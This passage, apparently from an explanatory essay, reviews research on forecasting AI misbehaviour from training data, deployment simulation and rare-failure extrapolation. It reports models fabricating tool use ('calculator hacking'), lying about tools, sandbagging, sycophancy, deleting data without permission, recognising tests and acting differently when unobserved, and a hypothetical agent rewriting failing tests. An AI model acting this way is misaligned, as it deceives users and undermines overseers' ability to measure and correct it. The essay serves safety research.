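Asking a strong model directly worked poorly. Chen and colleagues showed 17 frontier models the definition of the failure mode, a description of the target model and 100 of the training examples. None beat the lookup, which doesn't use the training data, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.653. The target models did even worse when they forecast their own behavior, but they are weaker than the other forecasters, so the task may just have been too hard for them.

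Three frontier models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 on their forecasts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had changed after training on the same data. Seeing the changes in a single weaker model produced most of the gain. To use this method, the company could first train a small model on the new data, although that is already a partial experiment.

### How the best forecaster works

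In the method that did best, a language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report to rate how strongly the data push toward each failure mode. A formula then turns four numbers into a probability *p*:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + 2.40*B* + 0.96*R* − 0.50*C* − 0.19*M*

Here *R* is the failure mode's past rate, *C* is the dataset's rating for that failure mode, and *B* is the dataset's highest rating for any failure mode. *M* is how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before training. All four are in standard deviations from their averages. If they are all average, the forecast is 12%. If *B* and *C* are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. The negative weight on *C* means little because *B* and *C* are so closely correlated (0.97), and dropping *C* doesn't make the forecasts worse.

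This forecaster has a Brier score of 0.134. Predicting the training set's overall rate, about 25%, for every question would score 0.174, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is about 23%. Its skill relative to the lookup, which scores 0.153, is only about 12%. The trained Inkling model scores 0.165, worse than the lookup. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same four numbers and combined them by its own judgment, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were far enough off to give it a Brier score of 0.206.

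The full method improves on the lookup most in choosing between datasets, which is where a developer needs the help. For any one failure mode, the lookup gives every dataset the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the full method reaches 0.79. But for a given dataset, reading the data doesn't help predict which failure modes will emerge in which models. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly a measure of how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak correction for the model.

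*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict the effect of training from a model's internal activity, which requires access that developers of commercial models rarely give. In one task, it forecast that an unwanted behavior would reach 23.2% after training, but the true rate was 63.4%. Forecasts based on keywords or on the meaning of the text gave 0%. The method's error was therefore about 37% smaller than theirs, but it still missed most of the change.

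### Using the forecasts to choose training data

Good forecasts should help developers remove harmful examples before training. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, one of the real collections. In each round, their system forecast which failure modes would emerge, and a classifier used the forecasts to find and delete examples that showed them, removing 244 in all. On the multiple-choice questions, all four target models were less misaligned when trained on the remaining examples than when trained on the full set.

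Most of these improvements were tiny. On average across failure modes, the share of misaligned answers fell by 1.1 percentage points for the smallest model and by 0.3 points or less for the others. Deleting 244 examples at random worked worse than using the forecasts for two models but better for GPT-4.1. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, using the forecasts didn't clearly help compared with leaving the data alone.

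UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for filtering to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of it with sycophantic business advice, forecast-based filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. The classifier also had trouble with flaws that consist of doing too little, such as sandbagging. In a test with known bad examples, it found only 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them.

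### From the trained subject to others

A developer could also train the model, measure the behavior on the subject of the training data, and use that measurement to forecast the behavior on other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues studied this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), using five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions. They then measured how often the same behavior appeared on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs.

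The two rates followed a simple pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28. Suppose *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8 for some pair of subjects. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice on the new subject 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 90%, its rate on the new subject would rise to 70%.

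For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and forecasting the fifth. The median R², which here measures improvement over always predicting the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the rates in the two subjects were nearly equal, so a naive forecast of equal rates would also have worked well. The line can fail for a particular model. When they trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

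This method is less ambitious than forecasting from the data alone, because it requires training the model first. The forecaster must also have measured other models on the new subject, so she can't use the method for behavior that nobody thought to test. If the company trains many versions of its agent, the method could still save it a lot of testing.

The results also help forecast the effect of changing the training method. Training for less time, or with the usual techniques against overfitting, mostly moved models along the same line, so they showed less unsafe behavior elsewhere mainly because they had learned less of it. Updating only the last three layers of the network flattened the line for unsafe advice, which means less of the behavior spread.

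Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping training early than Betley and colleagues, who tracked a different model and doubted that it would work. In the seven runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment became statistically significant. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be present before it is large enough to reach significance. But a forecaster who doesn't know how long training will last should be less confident about its side effects.

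### Training a model to predict its own generalization

Models can learn to predict their own answers, and researchers have tried to extend this to predicting how training would change those answers. In a preliminary project, they made 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each on a different subject such as careers or finance, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each. They then showed the original model a few examples from one dataset and a question about another subject, and trained it to give the answer that the copy trained on that dataset had given. They used half of the subjects for training and half for testing.

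With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the predicted answers were closer to the true level of harmfulness than those of an untrained model that had read the same examples. They also beat a strong baseline that used real results for the same test subject but ignored which dataset the copy had learned from. A half-billion-parameter model did not beat this baseline. The method also worked fairly well for a larger model on everyday preferences. For example, a copy that learned to name "artist" as its dream job became more likely to handle stress with creative activities.

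The researchers warn that these cases aren't very surprising. Anyone who has heard of emergent misalignment can guess that a model trained on bad career advice will also give bad financial advice. They tried to reproduce stranger effects from earlier work in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but got none that were truly unpredictable. In one attempt, a copy learned to call places by their old German names, such as Danzig. It then named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that is overly aggressive. The trained forecaster predicted Belgium and Montenegro. So it is still unknown whether a model can learn to foresee effects that people can't.

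### Known surprises and ordinary training runs

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause a surprising behavior, such as resisting shutdown. Other language models fail to predict the behavior from reading the datasets. The search changes a dataset, trains a small model on it, measures the behavior and keeps the most promising versions. It produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors.

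Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, some more surprising than others. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so their skill was 26%. This is the closest thing to a test of what a naive person would expect, and it suggests that people can't usually foresee how a model will generalize, at least in cases like these. A frontier model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. That seems to conflict with the poor results in *Alignment Forecasting*, but recognizing the direction in which a dataset pushes a model is probably easier than judging whether the effect will be large enough to count.

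Neither benchmark shows how well anyone would forecast an ordinary training run. Ye and colleagues searched for surprises, and Chen and colleagues put deliberate flaws into most of their datasets. In a company's normal work, "nothing unusual will happen" may be right almost every time. Suppose that 1% of ordinary runs cause a serious side effect. The best forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* is right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, it would perform as follows:

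| | Benchmark, 22% positive | Ordinary runs, 1% positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of always predicting "no" | 78% | 99% |
| Accuracy of the forecaster | 70% | 70% |
| Warnings per 1,000 runs | 390 | 307 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 39% | 2% |

The forecaster's probabilities would also need correcting. A forecast of 60% on the benchmark means odds of 1.5 to 1, which is 5.3 times the odds at the benchmark's base rate of 22%. With a base rate of 1%, the same evidence justifies a forecast of only about 5%. The forecaster could still be useful if checking a dataset takes little effort, because the company would find seven in ten of the harmful datasets by checking three in ten of all datasets.

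The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published the results of a large random sample of ordinary training runs. Developers also try to remove data whose bad effects they can foresee, so the bad effects that remain are likely to be surprising. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found out only after releasing the model that this dataset had made it more dishonest.

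## Forecasting misbehavior rates before release, against a no-change prediction

After training, a developer can run the new model instead of guessing from the training data how it will behave. But the developer still doesn't know how often the model will misbehave in millions of ordinary conversations with users. The previous-rate baseline predicts that this rate will be the same as the previous model's.

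Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a more careful forecast against this baseline, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and could use conversations with four successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Replaying old conversations

The researchers' method, deployment simulation, runs the new model on the old model's conversations. To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, they picked random user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, deleted everything after each message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then judged whether each reply showed each kind of misbehavior. The forecast rate for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking judged replies from real conversations with GPT-5.4 too.

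They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, hate and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behavior, such as inventing facts or claiming to work in the background after the conversation has paused. For these nine, the grader also read the model's private reasoning.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including some 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

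The team registered the categories, the scoring rule and its hypotheses in advance, and fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before any member looked at the outcomes. Its main hypothesis was that the simulation would have a lower average log loss than the previous-rate baseline.

The simulation had a lower log loss than the no-change prediction in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log loss was slightly higher. Williams and colleagues tested the average difference by considering every combination of signs for the 20 category differences. About 66% of these combinations favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so there is no sign that the simulation was better overall.

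### Two categories worked out

Suppose a share *r* of replies turns out to show some behavior, and the forecast was *p*. The average log loss per reply is −*r* ln *p* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*). When the rates are very small, the simulation's forecast *s* and the baseline's forecast *b* differ in log loss by about

difference ≈ *r* ln(*b* ÷ *s*) + (*s* − *b*)

A positive difference means the baseline predicted better. Higher forecasts do better on the first term, which comes from the replies that showed the behavior, and worse on the second, which comes from all the others. If we enter the rates per 100,000 replies, the result is the difference in total log loss over that many replies.

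| | Realized rate | Simulation | Previous rate | Log-loss difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 27.1 − 19.5 = +7.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −13.2 + 7.2 = −6.0 |

(The observed previous rate for hate was 17.8. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count, so that no forecast is exactly zero, and this raises it to 17.9.)

The simulation's predictions were too low by similar amounts, 42% for harassment and 36% for hate. The baseline was more accurate for harassment, missing by only 12%, because the rate had hardly changed since GPT-5.2. The rate of hate had more than doubled, so the baseline missed by 54% and the simulation was more accurate.

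### The average over all categories

If we subtract the log loss that someone who knew the exact rates would still have had, what remains is the avoidable loss. We can calculate it from the published rates, along with some other comparisons:

| GPT-5.4, all 20 categories | Simulation | Previous rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error, as a factor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest error, as a factor | 21 | 5 |
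| Correlation with realized rates (logarithms) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Avoidable log loss, total per 100,000 replies | 235 | 171 |

Measured by avoidable loss, the simulation's skill was about −37%. Three categories account for most of this, and the other 17 almost cancel out. The simulation did worse than the no-change prediction by 100 points on fabricated facts and by 57 on a behavior called calculator hacking, but did better by 97 on lying about tools. For lying about tools, it forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000, and the real rate was 207, up from 65 for the old model.

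Williams and colleagues emphasize a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realized rates across three releases. This is weak evidence of insight, as the correlations in the table show, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others and the previous rates already reflect those differences.

### Categories that changed and categories that didn't

The simulation did much better where behavior had changed. In the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the real rate than the baseline's in 8. In the other 9 categories, it was closer in only 3. Its skill, again measured by avoidable loss, was about 40% in the 11 categories that changed, but in the other 9 its avoidable loss was 12 times the baseline's.

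*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's public announcement of the study, compares the forecasts with the previous rate only in the categories that changed. OpenAI argues that these categories matter most for a release decision. That's reasonable, but the comparison is not quite fair to the baseline. A no-change forecast must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category that changed that much, and by less in all the others, so selecting the categories that changed most also selects those where the baseline did worst.

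Before the release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was the better forecast in four of them. A large predicted change was therefore no reason to trust the simulation over the previous rate in this release.

Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the overall result. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the simulation has a fixed bias that hurts its forecasts most where misbehavior rates changed little.

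A developer can measure that bias by also simulating the old model, whose real rate it knows. When GPT-5.2 answered its own users' messages again, the grader found harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The simulation was therefore the main reason the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low. Simulated harassment fell by 3% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Applying this change to the old model's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4, nearly as good as the baseline's. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, and the same calculation gives 31.4, which is closer to the real 39.0 than either original forecast.

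The study gives the figures needed for this correction in nine categories of harmful content. Their total avoidable loss is about 20 for the baseline, 17 for the simulation and 10 for the corrected forecast, so the correction would have raised the skill from 14% to about 50%. Nobody registered this forecast in advance, and nine categories from one release are not many. OpenAI has since begun to predict changes by comparing two simulations, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model.)

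### Three versions of the result

The forecasts went through several versions. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on March 6, 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. They analyzed the April forecasts, which were still blind, but the developer would not have had them when it decided to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its baselines. Williams and colleagues give the number of wins in each version in the June edition of their paper.

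| Version | Wins against the previous rate | Average log-loss difference per 100,000 replies | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| April forecasts, corrected baselines | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |

The last two rows differ because of one data-entry error. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 322.3, so the forecast easily beat the incorrect baseline but lost badly to the corrected one. Fixing the error changes the average over all 20 categories by 11 points. A result that depends so heavily on one category can't show which method is better in general.

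A more realistic simulation didn't always give a better forecast, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the actual rate of 63.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

Some decisions require knowing only whether a behavior will become more or less common. For evidence on harmful content, OpenAI usually uses "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If the new model fails more of them than the old one, we might expect more misbehavior in real use.

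Williams and colleagues compared these challenging-prompt tests with the simulation across three releases and nine categories, 27 cases in all. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

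Part of the gap comes from extremism. In all three releases, neither the old nor the new model failed any extremism prompts, so the tests gave no prediction, which the study counts as wrong. In the other ten cases with large changes, the tests were right seven times and the simulation nine times. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases.

To convert results on the challenging prompts into predicted rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating the three earlier models' test results to their rates in real use. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories and had the lower average log loss (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the fitted rates after seeing the outcomes.

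The tests also did worse than assuming no change, with an avoidable loss of about 70 over the nine categories, against 20 for the previous rate. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about nonviolent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's. OpenAI built these prompts to find weaknesses, and they may do that well, but passing them all is weak evidence of how often a model will fail elsewhere.

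### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had looked something up. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and reports that it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior.

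Deployment simulation appears to have succeeded in detecting calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1, an automated search for new kinds of misbehavior found it, although GPT-5 had never done it. OpenAI could therefore have known about the behavior before releasing GPT-5.1. But the researchers ran the search after the release, and this is a single case of a fairly common behavior.

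For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A no-change prediction, using the previous rate of 11.0, was too low by a factor of 3.2. The simulation also got the direction of the change wrong, forecasting a fall of about 85% when the rate more than tripled.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after the release. Any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment, since the users' messages are the same. They then compared this run with the original one on GPT-5.2's conversations, where any difference comes from changes in what users asked.

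The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT's users get, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was affected most, which makes sense because a model can only misuse a browser that works roughly as it does in real use.

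Users' messages also affect the misbehavior rate. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the models' instructions, but the variation still suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. The previous-rate baseline might also improve if it used the old model's last few weeks instead of all of its weeks.

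The researchers also searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They calculated that the search should have caught any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behavior would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least 10 times. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a behavior that appears 10 times or more, and the only evidence for that is the case of calculator hacking.

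### Models that recognize tests

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

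| | Real use | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit cheating or scheming. The copy mostly recognized the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

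Simulated conversations were much closer to real use. OpenAI reports that the copy labeled 5.1% of them as tests. All three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their real values. A commenter on a forum version of the announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked what makes a model suspicious in a simulation. The reply mentioned tool errors and other surprises that also happen in real use, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it.

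An agent's awareness that it is being evaluated can distort a forecast. Suppose the company's coding agent rewrites failing tests in 2% of jobs when it believes someone is evaluating it and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 99% of evaluations, the evaluations will show a rate of 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 2.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real jobs for evaluations, the rate in real use will be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. Running more evaluations would just measure the 2.1% more precisely. Comparing the agent with its predecessor wouldn't necessarily help either, because the new version might look safer only because it recognizes more evaluations.

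This worst case assumes that the agent acts on everything it can recognize. The 98.9–100% figure comes from a copy that was asked directly and saw the whole transcript. While working on a task, the model might never consider the question. The lower figures, which come from its own reasoning, are closer to what matters, but they leave out any recognition it doesn't write down.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. This awareness may also make a model look worse, because the model may behave carelessly if it thinks the situation isn't real. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна on later OpenAI research, describes models with more metagaming that followed warnings more often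 in real use than in similar tests. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the effect can't correct for it by raising every rate.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models.

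Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still informative. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in real use 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, reports that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate. Across all the forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37, in six categories connected to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single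 greeting.

Outsiders also can't read a commercial model's private reasoning, which the grader had used to judge dishonest conduct. Without it, the average error in these categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grade depends on how sure the model was.

Outsiders can't use the previous-rate baseline unless the company publishes its old model's real rates, so a forecast based on WildChat may be the best available to them. If companies did publish those rates, the baseline would be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the baseline was off by an average factor of about 1.8 (the geometric mean over the 20 categories), without running the new model.

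Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging their replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairwise comparisons. The two tests agree closely, but outsiders can't fully check their rankings against real use, because nobody outside the other companies knows how often those companies' models misbehave in it.

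### Replaying the work of agents

A chat reply usually needs few tools, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on the state of files and servers. An unreleased agent can't safely run these commands on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the response to each one.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, replaying the final stage of each task. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave the model that wrote them the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the model had all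 of it, about what guessing would give.

The researchers had improved the simulation over eight rounds against this judge, so another judge might do better. In the same kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. A convincing simulation can still produce an inaccurate forecast, because a single wrong response about who may delete a file could look plausible and change what the agent does.

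In one check of the simulation's accuracy, GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks and misbehaved at about the same rates as in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. The card lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

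The company with the coding agent could replay last month's bug reports through a new version in the same way. It could then compare how often the new and old versions rewrote tests, provided that the invented responses didn't make one version look better than the other.

### Other companies and less similar models

The GPT-5.4 result comes from one test on one company's chat service. The 20 categories aren't 20 independent tests, because a fault in the simulation can affect many of them at once. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 add some evidence, but the researchers made them after the fact.

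Successive GPT-5 models are also much alike, which helps both methods. A model trained very differently could make the old rates useless. It might also attract new kinds of requests, so the old conversations would no longer represent what users ask (distribution shift). Which forecast would lose more accuracy probably depends on whether the model or its users change more.

Each simulation covers only one reply, and the earlier turns still contain the old model's answers. The forecast therefore leaves out how the new model's answers would have changed what the user said next. In preliminary tests, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the estimates. Failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations need other methods.

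The grader is also a model, and this can make forecasts look better than they are. The "real rate" is the share of replies the grader flags, not the share that are actually harmful. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast will still match the outcome, but both will be half the true rate. The same would happen if a model learned to hide its intentions from a grader that reads its reasoning. False alarms are also a problem. The GPT-5.6 card describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise than the others, and that category had the largest effect on the GPT-5.4 result.

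Scoring a forecast also requires keeping the measurement the same until the outcomes are known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. Its new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. The card with the new forecast found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of that drop probably came from the change in measurement.

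## Extrapolating from small tests to rare failures and to groups of agents

A developer can replay old conversations to estimate the rate of a behavior that appears in dozens of every 100,000 replies, but not the rate of a failure that never appears in the replay. The naive forecast is that a failure nobody has seen in testing won't happen after release.

Suppose the company tests its coding agent on a million bug reports, and the agent never deletes customer data. If the agent deletes data once in ten million jobs on average, the test had about a 90% chance of showing no deletions. But over a billion jobs, the company should expect about 100. The test doesn't rule out a much higher rate either. At three deletions per million jobs, a test of a million jobs would show none about 5% of the time (0.999997^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05), and the company should expect about 3,000 deletions over a billion jobs.

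### Elicitation probability

A failure can be rare because few queries provoke it, or because even those queries provoke it only occasionally. If we check one answer per query, we can't tell a query that provokes the failure once in a thousand tries from one that never does. Researchers therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query provokes the failure on a given try.

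Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

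### Fitting a line to the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. They first convert each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*, from −2.22 at 0.01% to −1.93 at 0.1% and 0.37 at 50%. Jones and colleagues then assume that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of queries that score above *ψ* follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

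ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* new queries, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in *n* exceeds, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

(The published formula has the wrong sign for *b*.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of this largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the number of values grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that produces the straight line. A language model's scores need not follow this form, so Jones and colleagues had to test whether they do.

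Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 bug reports. The highest probability of deleting customer data is 0.1% and the tenth-highest is 0.01%. If the company had run the agent once on each report, it would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no deletions. About one report in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth-highest. If all ten scores lie on a line through these two points, *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4, which gives these forecasts:

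| Number of reports | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The same line also gives the frequency of dangerous reports. For example, about one report in 6.6 million should have a deletion probability of at least 10%. The company can use the whole set of forecast probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one deletion, which can be high even if no single report is very dangerous.

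### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular piece of harmful information. For misaligned actions, they used about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. Under each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the worse of two options in questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

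They made most forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on up to 90,000, so the larger set was up to about 900 times bigger. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolated from that. The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, converted from its average logarithmic error.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
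| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: highest probability | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

The line was better in every row, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a public summary of the paper, reports that 86% of misuse forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes in the paper, the share was 72%. The size of the test mattered more than how far the forecast extrapolated. Forecasts from 100 queries were typically off by a factor of about 100, and those from 1,000 queries by about 22. The line also made the more dangerous error, underestimating the probability,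 less often than the normal distribution did (34% of misuse forecasts compared with 72%).

The normal distribution isn't a naive baseline, because it also extrapolates. A no-change forecast would be that the highest probability among the new queries will equal the highest one in the test. Jones and colleagues report this comparison only for a smaller experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query 100 or 500 times and the forecasts went up to 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.29 for no change and 0.12 for the line, a skill of 59%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the line's error as 0.172, which would lower the skill to 41%.)

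The no-change forecast did worst in the cases that mattered most, where the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% among the new queries. The line predicted a value above 50% in three quarters of these cases. But these cases were selected because the value did exceed 50%, so they can't show how often the line would have predicted that wrongly.

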